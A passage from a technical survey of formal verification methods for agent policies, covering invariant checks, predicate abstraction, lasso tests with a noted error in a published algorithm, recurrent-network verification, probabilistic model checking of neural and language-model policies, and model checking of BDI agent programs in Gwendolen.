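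The method automatically checks whether a proposed region of states is an invariant. It first bounds the network's outputs over the whole region and checks whether all the resulting next states stay inside. If they do, the check succeeds. If they all fall outside, the region is not an invariant. Otherwise, the method cuts the region in half along each dimension and repeats the procedure on each part. For infinite state spaces it may never stop splitting, although it always finished in the experiments.

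In these experiments, a network steers an object through a rectangular region. In the non-deterministic version, a continuous disturbance reduces each move to between 50% and 100% of the intended distance. For a network with two layers of 48 neurons, the general solver alone took 3,002 seconds, while the divided check took 0.42 seconds. The general solver reached its one-hour limit on every larger network. The divided check took 5.23 seconds on the largest, which has two layers of 1,024 neurons. It proved all nine networks safe for runs of any length.

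In the deterministic version, the method rejected the proposed invariant for one of the nine networks. That network may still be safe, because a different set might be an invariant. Zhou and Tripakis supplied the same hand-written proposal for every network and leave generating proposals automatically to future work. Their object also has only two coordinates, so a split along every dimension produces four parts. With ten coordinates, it would produce 1,024.

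### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction builds an invariant from a list of simple conditions, called predicates. It groups all states in which the same predicates are true, and each group becomes one abstract state. One abstract state can lead to another if some real state in the first group has a successor in the second. A search over the abstract states covers every real run and possibly some impossible ones. If the search reaches no unsafe group, the groups it reached together form an invariant.

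Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) adapted this technique to neural policies in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. An abstract transition also requires the network to choose the relevant action in the real state. In an earlier version with the same title, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021) define the state variables as integers in bounded ranges, so there are finitely many states, unlike in NANES, but usually too many to list.

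For example, let a robot's battery charge be a whole number from 0 to 100, starting at 100. A job uses between 5 and 20 units, and a visit to the charger adds 10. The network sends the robot to work if the charge is at least 30 or, because of a fault, if it is 4 or less. Otherwise it sends the robot to the charger. The unsafe state is a charge of 0.

With the single predicate "charge at least 1", there are two abstract states, empty and not empty. The not-empty state can lead to the empty one, because at a charge of 3 the network chooses work and the battery runs out. This is a false alarm. The real robot never gets down to 3, because its charge is at least 30 when it starts a job and at least 10 afterward. Adding the predicate "charge at least 10" removes the alarm. From any charge of 10 or more, the next charge is also 10 or more, so the search stays in one abstract state and never reaches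 an empty battery.

An abstraction that ignored the policy could not prove this, because five jobs in a row can empty a full battery. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) reports that the 2022 method outperformed this standard form of abstraction on planning problems with non-deterministic actions. It also notes that users had to supply the predicates by hand and that most of the method's optimisations work only for ReLU networks.

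In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated the choice of predicates. Their tool takes an abstract path to an unsafe state and tests whether a real run can follow it. If not, the tool adds predicates that exclude the path and searches again. This is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. With a neural policy, a path can also be false because the network would choose a different action in one of the states, even if the environment permits every step. The five jobs in a row are such a path, because after four of them the charge is at least 20 but may be below 30, in which case the network would choose the charger.

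Their approach was the only one in these experiments that proved any policies safe. The others included an encoding of the problem for nuXmv, an established model checker. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, then studied how to fit the predicates to the particular policy.

### Lassos

An invariant shows that something never happens. To refute a claim that something eventually happens, one can look for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, forming a loop. The same outcomes are possible each time the system returns to that state, so it can repeat the loop forever.

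In FrozenLake, two consecutive visits to tile 1 form a lasso, which proves that AF goal is false. An invariant could not show this, because other runs reach the goal.

These methods complement each other and checks with a time limit:

| Requirement on every run | One way to prove it | Ways to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| φ always holds | An invariant within φ | A finite run that violates φ |
| φ eventually holds | A deadline by which φ has held on every run | A lasso that avoids φ, or an invariant outside φ |
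| ψ holds until φ does | A deadline by which this has happened on every run | A finite run on which ψ fails too soon, or either of the refutations of "φ eventually holds" |

Each method can fail to give an answer. A run over real numbers can avoid its goal forever without exactly repeating a state. For example, if the tank starts at 2 metres and it rains at every step, the levels are 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, which never repeat and never reach 4.5 metres. The invariant from 1 to 4 settles this case. But if a system has some runs that reach the goal and others that avoid it without repeating a state, neither an invariant nor a lasso would refute the claim.

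### An error in the printed lasso test

Hosseini and colleagues correctly define a lasso as a single path that revisits a state, but their printed algorithm tests a weaker condition. At each step, it calculates the set of states that the system can be in without having reached the goal. If the sets for two steps share a state, it reports that the property is false.

A system with five states shows why this is not enough. The initial states are A and B, and the goal is D. State A leads to C, B to E, E to C, C to D, and D only to itself. The two runs, A → C → D and B → E → C → D, both reach the goal, so the property is true.

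| Step | States possible without having reached D |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, B |
| 1 | C, E |
| 2 | C |

The sets for steps 1 and 2 share C, so the printed algorithm returns "false" at step 2. But one run visits C only at step 1 and the other only at step 2. The accompanying proof relies on the same mistaken inference, that if the sets for two steps share a state, a single path passes through it at both times. The conference paper and its preprint contain the same algorithm.

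The error can occur without non-determinism, since every state in this example has one successor. It is likely to matter most when the initial states form a region. Suppose a robot starts anywhere between 0 and 2 metres and moves 1 metre to the right each second until it reaches a goal at 5 metres. After one second it is between 1 and 3 metres, which overlaps the starting region. The printed test would report a lasso after this first step, although the robot always reaches the goal.

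A simple repair is to give the program variables for the successive states of one run and require two of these states to be equal. A binary variable for each earlier step can select the step the run returns to. This is an ordinary search for one run, so it fits the MILP encoding well. Because solvers accept small errors, an engineer should also check that the run returns to exactly the same state, not just to within a millionth of it.

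It is unclear from the pseudocode which test the software performs. If the software follows the pseudocode, a "false" result for an "eventually" property needs confirmation, but a proof that every run meets a deadline is unaffected.

### The hidden state as part of the transition system

A policy with memory carries a hidden state, which is a set of numbers, from one decision to the next. At each step it maps the current observation o and hidden state h to an action a and a new hidden state h′. For example, it can distinguish two tiles that look alike if its hidden state records how the agent reached them.

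A policy with memory is usually implemented as a recurrent neural network. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, define a recurrent layer as y_t = ReLU(W·x_t + V·y_(t−1) + b), where x_t is the layer's input at step t, y_t is its output, W and V are weight matrices, and b contains the biases. The only difference from an ordinary layer is the term V·y_(t−1), which feeds the layer's previous output back into it.

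The states of the transition system are pairs (x, h) of an environment state x and a hidden state h. The current pair determines the action, so the policy is stateless over these pairs. The definitions of invariants and lassos therefore apply unchanged, but each invariant or lasso must cover h as well as x.

Leaving out the hidden state can produce a false lasso. Suppose a robot waits at its dock while its hidden state counts from 0 to 3, then sets off for its goal. During the wait, the environment state stays the same, but the pair of environment state and hidden state changes at every step. Comparing environment states alone would wrongly suggest that the robot can wait for ever.

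The 2019 method by Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues avoids hidden states by unrolling the recurrent network into a feed-forward one that receives the whole history of observations. The unrolled network for the tenth decision contains ten copies of the recurrent layer, so separate networks for the first ten decisions could need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies. Hosseini and Lomuscio instead define each step's constraints in terms of the hidden state from the previous step, so ten decisions need only ten copies. This method, called recursive MILP in the 2025 paper, gives exact answers for properties with a time limit.

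Hosseini and Lomuscio also give a test for "always safe". It calculates every action that the agent might take when its observations come from safe states, then checks whether each of these actions, taken in any safe state, leads to another safe state. Passing the test proves that the system is always safe, but many safe systems fail because the test doesn't track which action the agent takes in which state. In FrozenLake, the example policy uses each of the four directions on at least one tile, and going right from tile 2 leads to a hole. The test would therefore fail even though the policy never goes right on tile 2.

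### Bound propagation through time

Hosseini and colleagues speed up recursive MILP with bound propagation through time, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number in the environment state and the hidden state. At each step, it passes these bounds through the policy and the environment to get bounds for the next step. If the final bounds satisfy the property, the property holds. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown", because the bounds usually include combinations of values that cannot occur.

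Their example is a small recurrent network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1 at every step. It computes

- y1 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- y2 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- z = max(0, y1 − y2 + the previous z), where z starts at 0.

The task is to show that z is at most 2 after two steps and after three. Bound propagation gives a range of 0 to 1 for y1 and 0 to 2 for y2, so y1 − y2 is at most 1. The upper bound on z is therefore 1 after the first step, 2 after the second and 3 after the third, which proves the property for two steps but not for three.

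In fact, z never rises above 0. If x2 is at least x1, then y1 − y2 = (x2 − x1) − (x1 + x2) = −2·x1, which is not positive. If x2 is smaller, y1 is 0, so y1 − y2 is again not positive. The bounds do not reflect this because they allow y1 to be 1 while y2 is 0, which no pair of inputs can produce. The error then builds up in the memory by one unit per step.

The bounds are still useful when they cannot settle the question. They show that x1 + x2 is never negative, so the second neuron always outputs x1 + x2 and needs no binary variable. Hosseini and colleagues call this use of the bounds adaptive splitting. It extends the treatment of stably active and inactive neurons to a policy with memory and leaves the MILP solver fewer cases to explore. Their tool runs bound propagation first and uses recursive MILP with adaptive splitting if the answer is "unknown".

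The printed version of bound propagation has a fault in its last step, which checks whether c·x ≤ d. It evaluates c·x at only two points, one with every variable at its lower bound and one with every variable at its upper bound. For x1 − x2 ≤ 0.5, with both variables between 0 and 1, both points give 0, so the algorithm reports a proof. But at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the difference is 1. A correct check uses upper bounds for positive coefficients and lower bounds for negative ones. The fault does not affect the published results, because those that rely on bound propagation alone each limit a single angle.

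### Cart Pole and Pendulum

Hosseini and colleagues tested properties without a time limit on two standard control tasks, using recurrent policies and a limit of 10,000 seconds per check. In Cart Pole, the pole's angle must always stay at or below a bound ε and the cart within 1 unit of the centre. The two searches for invariants ran for up to nine steps. The table gives their results, with times in seconds:

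| Policy | ε = π/40 | ε = π/30 | ε = π/20 | ε = π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 neurons | refuted, 2.7 | refuted, 2.3 | refuted, 2.0 | refuted, 2.3 |
| One layer of 32 neurons | proved, 41.3 | timeout | no invariant reported, 7,571.2 | timeout |
| Two layers of 16 neurons | proved, 9.8 | proved, 5.3 | proved, 9.3 | proved, 11.7 |

For the policy with 32 neurons, the proof that the angle never exceeds π/40 makes the other three checks unnecessary, because it also rules out angles above π/30, π/20 and π/10. The check for π/20 ended at the eighth step without finding an invariant. If it ended in a refutation, it would contradict the proof for π/40.

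The proofs for the policy with two layers seem inconsistent with the printed algorithm. For the three smaller values of ε, Hosseini and colleagues report a maximal invariant at the first step, where the algorithm checks whether every state in the state space satisfies the property. Some states do not, because the cart's position ranges from −4.8 to 4.8 and the property limits it to between −1 and 1. The result would make sense if the software started from the states that satisfy the property and found that no transition leaves that set, but the paper does not describe such a search. The paper also gives the upright starting angle as π/2, which is outside its stated range for the angle and violates every bound tested. The intended value is presumably 0.

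Because of these discrepancies, the reported proofs need to be checked against the software before anyone relies on them, although the discrepancies do not show that the policies are unsafe. Checking an invariant takes fairly little computation, because it involves only one step from each state in the set.

In Pendulum, the policy has to swing the free end up to a height of at least 1 − ε at some point. Hosseini and colleagues searched for lassos and deadlines up to 20 steps. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases. The checks took 32 to 183 seconds with one layer of 10 neurons and 2,156 to 6,903 seconds with one layer of 20. With two layers of 10, the check for the easiest target took 8,626 seconds and the other three timed out. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the smallest policy performs worst. The validity of any refutations behind this conclusion depends on whether the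 software looks for a real lasso or only for overlapping sets.

Checking a policy with twenty neurons in one layer took many times longer than checking one with ten, and arranging the twenty in two layers made it slower still. All these policies are tiny compared with modern networks.

### Lunar Lander and the claimed speed-up

The third task compares three methods on a property with a time limit. A lander descends in wind, which makes the environment non-deterministic, and its policy has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. The property is that the lander's tilt is less than ε after exactly t steps. For ε = π/30, the times in seconds were:

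| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive MILP (2023) | With bounds and adaptive splitting (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Abandoning unrolling produced the largest gain. At five steps, recursive MILP was more than 100 times faster than the unrolling method, which finished none of the checks for six or more steps. Hosseini and Lomuscio reported no experiments in 2023, so the times for recursive MILP come from the implementation that the 2025 paper used for its comparison.

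In Hosseini and colleagues' own measurements, their additions made verification 1.3 to 4.1 times faster than recursive MILP alone across all the checks from four to ten steps. At ten steps and ε = π/30, it was 3.5 times faster. These results do not support their claim that verification is about ten times faster, particularly for larger numbers of steps. The improvement exceeded ten times only in the early steps where bound propagation settled the question without a solver, as in the three-step check, which took 0.2 seconds.

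The advantage tends to increase with the number of steps, so it might reach a factor of ten on longer runs, but the experiments stop at ten steps. In another test with two or four agents, each with two recurrent layers of eight neurons, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

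## Environments with probabilities

If the modeller gives each next state a probability, a verifier can calculate how likely a violation is instead of only whether one can occur.

Engineers usually state such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which replaces "on all paths" and "on some path" with a bound on probability. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the example P≥0.99(¬collision U goal), which means that, with probability at least 0.99, a robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way. A model checker can also return the probability itself, which can then be compared with any threshold. For example, a policy that reaches its goal with probability 0.82 satisfies P≥0.8(◇ goal) but violates P≥0.9(◇ goal).

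### FrozenLake with equal chances

Suppose the chosen move and the two slips in FrozenLake each have probability 1/3. If two of these lead to the same tile, their probabilities add up. Under the original example policy, tile 9 therefore leads to itself with probability 2/3 and to tile 8 with probability 1/3. The policy fixes every choice, so the system is a Markov chain.

To reach the goal in exactly four steps, the agent has to go from tile 1 to tile 2 or 4, then to tile 5, then to tile 6 or 8, and then to tile 9. There are four such runs, each with probability (1/3)^4 = 1/81, so the total probability is 4/81, or about 4.9%. No run reaches the goal sooner, so this is also the probability of reaching it within four steps, and P≥0.05(◇≤4 goal) is narrowly false.

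The same result comes from calculating the probability of each tile step by step:

| Step | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 4 | Tile 5 | Tile 6 | Tile 8 | Tile 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7/27 | 7/27 | 5/27 | 4/27 | 2/27 | 2/27 | 0 |
| 4 | 19/81 | 18/81 | 12/81 | 16/81 | 6/81 | 6/81 | 4/81 |

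Continuing the calculation gives a probability of about 38% that the agent reaches the goal within ten steps. On average it needs 16.5 steps.

"The agent eventually reaches the goal" was false without probabilities, because the agent can bump into the edge at tile 1 forever, but P≥1(◇ goal) is true. From every reachable tile, the agent has at least a 1/81 chance of reaching the goal within the next four steps, so the chance that it has not reached the goal after 4n steps is at most (80/81)^n, which shrinks toward 0 as n grows. The run that stays on tile 1 forever still exists, but its probability is 0.

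### Querying the policy state by state

If the environment has finitely many states, a tool can build the Markov chain without analysing the network's weights. COOL-MC, which connects trained policies to the model checker Storm, does this in three steps:

1. It starts in the initial state and runs the policy to get an action.
2. It adds the possible next states of that action, with their probabilities, and ignores all other actions. It repeats this for every new state until none are left.
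3. It passes the resulting chain, called the induced Markov chain, to Storm, which calculates the probability of the property numerically.

For the FrozenLake policy, this takes seven queries, one for each reachable tile.

The first version of COOL-MC assumed that a policy always chooses the same action in the same state. Many trained policies are stochastic. They assign a probability to each action and draw one at random according to those probabilities. For these policies, the tool followed only the most likely action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) follows every action that has a positive probability. If a policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "up" leads to a given state with probability 0.2, then "up" contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving to that state. The total probability is the sum of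 the contributions from all actions.

The two methods were compared on three games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall while objects fall. In Avoidance, an agent moves around a grid with two moving obstacles.

| Property | Most likely action only: states | Probability | Seconds | Actual policy: states | Probability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
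| Freeway: reaches the other side | 123 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 496 | 0.7 | 11 |
| Freeway: turns back to the start | 21 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 272 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 8,192 | 0.0 | 146 | 40,960 | 1.0 | 1,313 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 625 | 0.84 | 1.5 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 1,325 |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives a collision probability of 0, but under the actual policy the player eventually collides with probability 1. A policy that rarely makes a dangerous move can produce this result, because without a time limit, a small risk that keeps recurring becomes a certainty. The probability of 1 therefore doesn't show whether the player usually collides after ten steps or after ten million. A property with a deadline, like the one for Avoidance, is more informative.

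The size of the network has little effect on the checking time, because the tool only runs the network and does not analyze its neurons. In the MILP encodings, by contrast, each additional neuron can add a binary variable. Gross and Spieker list 1,024 neurons for the Crazy Climber network and 64 for the Avoidance network. Yet the tool took about 32 milliseconds per state for Crazy Climber and 85 for Avoidance, probably because each Avoidance state has about 57 transitions and each Crazy Climber state has fewer than seven.

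The number of reachable states matters far more. Adding one variable with ten possible values to the environment can multiply the number of states by ten. A stochastic policy also reaches more states than one that always takes its most likely action, and in Avoidance it reached 25 times as many. The method can't handle real-valued states, like the cart's, without rounding them.

### Language models as policies

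Because the tool treats the policy as a black box, it can even check a large language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, describe each state to a model in words, ask for the next action, and convert the answer into an action the environment accepts. The model receives no record of earlier states, so the policy is memoryless. They fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always produces the same answer.

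The experiments tested five small open models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: a larger FrozenLake with 16 tiles and four holes, a taxi that must not run out of fuel, and a simple stock market in which the trader must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure and includes a policy trained by reinforcement learning for comparison.

| Policy | Falls into a hole | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
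|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained policy | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the ice is misleading because its policy avoids the holes but never reaches the goal. The policy reaches only four tiles. On this map, the only way to do that without risking a hole is to choose "up" on every tile of the top row, where the agent slides back and forth forever. The requirement should have been to reach the goal without first falling into a hole, which PCTL can express.

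The trained policy's 18% chance of falling in is close to the lowest possible for an agent that tries to reach the goal. Gross later calculated that no policy on this grid reaches the goal with a probability above 0.822.

These results apply to a model together with its prompt, the program that interprets its answers, and the fixed seeds. Changing the wording of the prompt creates a different policy. Without fixed seeds, the tool would have to treat the model as a stochastic policy, which requires the probabilities of its possible answers. Ollama, the software that ran the models, did not provide them.

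With language models, the time each query takes can also matter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took 15,276 seconds on a FrozenLake chain with only 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state. Llama 3.2 took 13 seconds for the same number of states.

In Gross's 2026 work, the language model writes the policy instead of acting as one. It receives a description of the environment and the required property, and writes every weight of a small ReLU network. Storm then checks the network. If the property fails, the language model gets the computed probability and some sample decisions to help it revise the weights. Gross tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro on FrozenLake, a taxi task and a stock market. In all 18 runs, the first network achieved the best possible probability. The networks had at most two layers of 32 neurons, and the largest environment had 16,496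 states.

Two of the taxi results show why a check of the whole system is necessary:

- One requirement was that the taxi must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel until it has completed two jobs. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. After the language model corrected it using a list of optimal actions, that share rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. The few remaining errors evidently lay on the taxi's route. One round of feedback from Storm repaired the network.
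- All six networks written for two jobs completed them with probability 1. When Gross checked the same networks on three jobs, four succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The first check had ended after the second job, so it could not reveal a fault in what the taxi did next.

### Boxes, polyhedra and probability intervals

A continuous environment has too many states to query one by one, so a verifier has to group them into regions. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) uses boxes, which give each variable a lower and upper limit. In its experiments, a network balances a pendulum or a pole on a cart, and a fault makes each action happen twice with probability 0.2.

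The method bounds the network's output over a box to determine which actions it can choose there. If the bounds allow more than one action, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the calculation on each half, until each part has only one possible action or reaches a minimum size. For each part, it then calculates one box that contains every possible next state under the normal action and another that does so for the fault.

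The result is a finite Markov decision process whose probabilities come from the faults and whose choices represent which part of the box contains the real state. The model checker takes the worst choice at every step, so the calculated probability of failure is an upper bound for every starting point in the box. For seven steps, the pendulum model had about 160,000 states and the whole procedure took roughly 50 minutes.

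With a stochastic policy, the probability of an action can vary within a region, so *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) labels each transition with an interval of probabilities. The network gives every action a score z, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^z for each action by the sum of these values over all actions. Softmax is not piecewise-linear, so the method uses a MILP solver to bound the scores and then calculates bounds on the probabilities from them.

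Suppose there are two actions and both scores lie between 0 and 1 throughout a region. The first action's probability is highest when its score is 1 and the other is 0, which gives e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and lowest in the opposite case, at about 0.27. The paper's formula uses 1 minus the other action's lowest score instead of the lowest score itself. In this example that would give an upper bound of 0.5, which is too low, so the formula presumably contains a misprint.

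Intervals can make the final bound too high. Suppose a risky action causes an immediate crash, and the agent takes it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 at each of two steps. The method has to allow for 0.3 at both steps, which gives a crash probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. If every real run has 0.3 at one step and 0.1 at the other, the true crash probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. To reduce this error, the method splits any region where the interval for some action is wider than a chosen limit.

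The main case study is adaptive cruise control. The car in front drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the policy makes the car behind speed up or slow down at 1 metre per second squared. The car behind starts 3 to 10 metres back at 26 to 32 metres per second and must not overtake the other within seven steps. The environment is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

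Bacci and Parker analysed this policy with three kinds of region: boxes, octagons, and polyhedra whose sides follow directions chosen for the task. They also tested a shortcut that merges a new region into an earlier one that contains it. The table gives the upper bounds on the probability of failure.

| Regions | Interval limit 0.33 | 0.33, with merging | Interval limit 0.5 | 0.5, with merging |
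|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.040 | 0.084 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Octagons | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Other polyhedra | 0.038 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

All twelve numbers describe the same policy. If all are valid upper bounds, its probability of failure is at most 0.031, the lowest of them, from any starting point. That bound took 152 minutes to calculate, while the bound of 0.62 took 29. A policy with a high bound may still be safe. In another task, where a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing, an analysis using boxes with merging gave a bound of 0.63, while an analysis using octagons proved that failure was impossible within 20 steps.

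In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) use a similar method to analyse VerticalCAS. They divide the states into cells and use a network verifier to find which advisories are possible in each. If several are possible, they assume the most dangerous one, and if an outcome could lead to several cells, they assume the worst of those. Making the cells small only near the boundaries between advisories, rather than everywhere, reduced the time to analyse the networks from an estimated 4.4 hours to about 11 minutes. The number of cells can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method does not suit policies that receive images.

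### Recurrent policies and finite-state controllers

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a good policy often needs memory. If the policy is a recurrent network, there can be too many pairs of environment state and hidden state to list, even if the environment has only a few states.

Steven Carr, Nils Jansen and Ufuk Topcu solve this problem by extracting a finite-state controller from the network. The controller has a fixed number of memory states. For each memory state and observation, it specifies an action and the next memory state. Combining it with the POMDP gives a finite Markov chain whose states pair an environment state with a memory state. A model checker can analyse this chain. If the property fails, they use the counterexample to find poor decisions and improve the policy.

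FrozenLake with two tiles that look alike is a small example. A controller can remember one bit, which it sets to 0 whenever it observes tile 1 and to 1 whenever it observes tile 5. It goes left on tile 1, right on tiles 5 and 8, and down on tiles 6 and 9. On either of the two tiles that look alike, it goes up if the bit is 0 and left if the bit is 1.

Only seven of the 18 pairs of tile and bit are reachable:

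| Tile | Bit | Next tiles, each with probability 1/3 unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 (probability 2/3), 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 5, 6, 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 5, 8, 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 8, 9 (probability 2/3) |

No pair contains a hole, so the controller is safe. It never reaches tile 2 with bit 0 or tile 4 with bit 1, so the bit always identifies the ambiguous tile correctly. The agent needs 21 steps on average to reach the goal, the same as the stateless policy for the same sensor, so the memory does not make the agent faster here.

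A result about an extracted controller applies to the original network only if both choose the same actions after every possible sequence of observations. Extraction groups many hidden states together, which can change some decisions. The simplest solution is to deploy the controller instead of the network.

Bacci and Parker note that this line of work handles discrete environments, not continuous ones. Marzari and colleagues list it among the methods that analyse a single decision, although a model checker that receives the combined chain analyses whole runs. Carr, Jansen and Topcu, with Sebastian Junges, later used shields, which prevent an agent with partial observation from taking unsafe actions while it learns. A shield restricts what the policy can do, so it is an alternative to checking a finished policy.

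### What the two kinds of result depend on

The example policy for FrozenLake provably avoids the holes however likely each slip is, but its chance of reaching the goal by a deadline can vary greatly with that likelihood. If each slip has probability s, the probability of reaching the goal in four steps is (1 − s)² × s × (1 − 2s), which is 4.9% when s is 1/3 but less than 1% when s is 1/100. The average time to the goal rises from 16.5 steps to about 204, because this policy reaches the goal only by slipping. An engineer who overestimates how slippery the ice is will expect the agent to arrive much sooner than it does.

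A worst-case model, however, may be too strict to be useful. In the VerticalCAS model that Katz, Julian and colleagues use, the pilot responds after a short delay and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. A worst-case check would have to consider a pilot who accelerates in the wrong direction at every step, and hardly any collision avoidance system could pass. A probabilistic check can include this case and weight it by its probability.

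The result depends on both the 20% figure and the assumption that the pilot's responses are independent. The model draws a new response each second, so the chance of five wrong responses in a row is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. But a pilot who misunderstands an advisory will probably keep misunderstanding it. If this happens in one encounter in 100, five wrong responses in a row are about 30 times as likely as in the model.

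*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) calculates exact probabilities for learned treatment policies on ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that represents sepsis treatment as a Markov decision process. These probabilities are exact for the benchmark, but they are only as accurate for real patients as the benchmark's transition probabilities are.

If the modeller cannot justify a single probability, a range may be enough. Suppose measurements show only that each slip on the ice has a probability between 0.30 and 0.35, the same on every tile. The chance of reaching the goal in four steps then lies between 4.4% and 5.9%. Interval models can represent both this uncertainty about the environment and the uncertainty that comes from grouping states.

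## How checking agents written in symbolic languages differs

A BDI agent runs a program of beliefs, goals and plans that a person wrote. A model checker can execute this program step by step, so it does not have to encode the agent's decisions as linear constraints. It can also check properties about what the agent believes or intends, which the logics for neural policies cannot express.

### A small BDI program

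The battery robot that illustrated predicate abstraction, with its charge of 0 to 100 units, can also serve here. A BDI version needs one goal and two plans:

```
Goal:   jobs_done [achieve]

Plans:  +!jobs_done : { ~B low }  <-  +working, do_job, -working;
        +!jobs_done : { B low }   <-  charge;
```

The code is in the style of Gwendolen, a language for verifiable agents that Dennis and Farwer describe in *Gwendolen*. Each plan has a trigger, a guard in braces and a body. Here the trigger is adopting the goal jobs_done. The guard ~B low means the agent does not believe its battery is low. In the body, + adds a belief, − removes one, and the other entries are actions. "Achieve" means the agent keeps the goal and keeps planning for it until it believes jobs_done.

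In a symbolic agent language, a belief is a statement stored in the agent's belief base, whether or not it is true. An intention is a data structure that holds the steps the agent has selected for a goal.

Gwendolen repeats a reasoning cycle with six stages:

1. Select an intention.
2. Find the plans whose triggers and guards match.
3. Select one of these plans.
4. Carry out the next step, such as an action or a change of belief.
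5. Collect percepts, which are reports from the sensors.
6. Collect messages from other agents.

By default, the agent takes the first intention in its list and the first plan that applies. A percept creates an intention to change the belief base instead of changing it immediately, so that a plan can first take account of how reliable the information is.

The robot starts without the belief "low", so it selects the first plan and does a job. If the sensor then reports a low battery, the robot adds this belief. Its goal is still open, so it plans again, and now only the second plan applies.

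### Running every execution

The MCAPL framework, whose name stands for Model-checking Agent Programming Languages, turns such a program into a transition system by running it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, describe its two main parts. The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a set of Java classes for building interpreters, and Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is the model checker. A check works as follows:

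1. A language designer builds an interpreter from the AIL's classes for beliefs, intentions, plans and the stages of a reasoning cycle. This took about two weeks for GOAL, another BDI language.
2. The engineer writes an environment in Java, which supplies percepts and responds to actions.
3. AJPF runs the interpreter and the environment on Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. This tool can save the state of a running program and return to it. At every random choice it tries one option, follows the run, and then goes back to try the others.
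4. After each reasoning cycle, AJPF checks the property. If the program has returned to a state that AJPF has already examined, AJPF goes back to the last untried option.

With several agents, the order in which they act is another source of branching. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes a scheduler that chooses at each step which of the awake agents will run next.

The environment can supply percepts at random instead of simulating the physical world. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) does this each time the agent acts, so AJPF explores every combination of percepts. For the battery robot, "low" may appear or disappear after any action. Some of the resulting runs are impossible, such as one where the battery is never low however many jobs the robot does, but a property that holds on every run holds whatever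 the sensors report.

### Properties about beliefs and goals

AJPF's property language combines linear temporal logic with five operators:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B f | The agent believes f |
| G f | The agent has the goal f |
| I f | The agent has the goal f and has selected a plan for it |
| A f | The last action that changed the environment was the agent's action f |
| P f | An agent could perceive f in the environment, whether or not any agent has |

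When there are several agents, the first four operators also name the agent. The language cannot express beliefs about other agents' beliefs. It also has no "next" operator, partly because it is not always clear what counts as one step of a BDI program.

A refers to the agent's last action, so it can stay true after the agent's beliefs change. Suppose the battery robot must never start a job while it believes its battery is low. Writing this as □(A do_job ⇒ ¬B low), where ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not", gives a formula that is false even for the correct program, because the robot can come to believe its battery is low after a job, while that job is still its last action.

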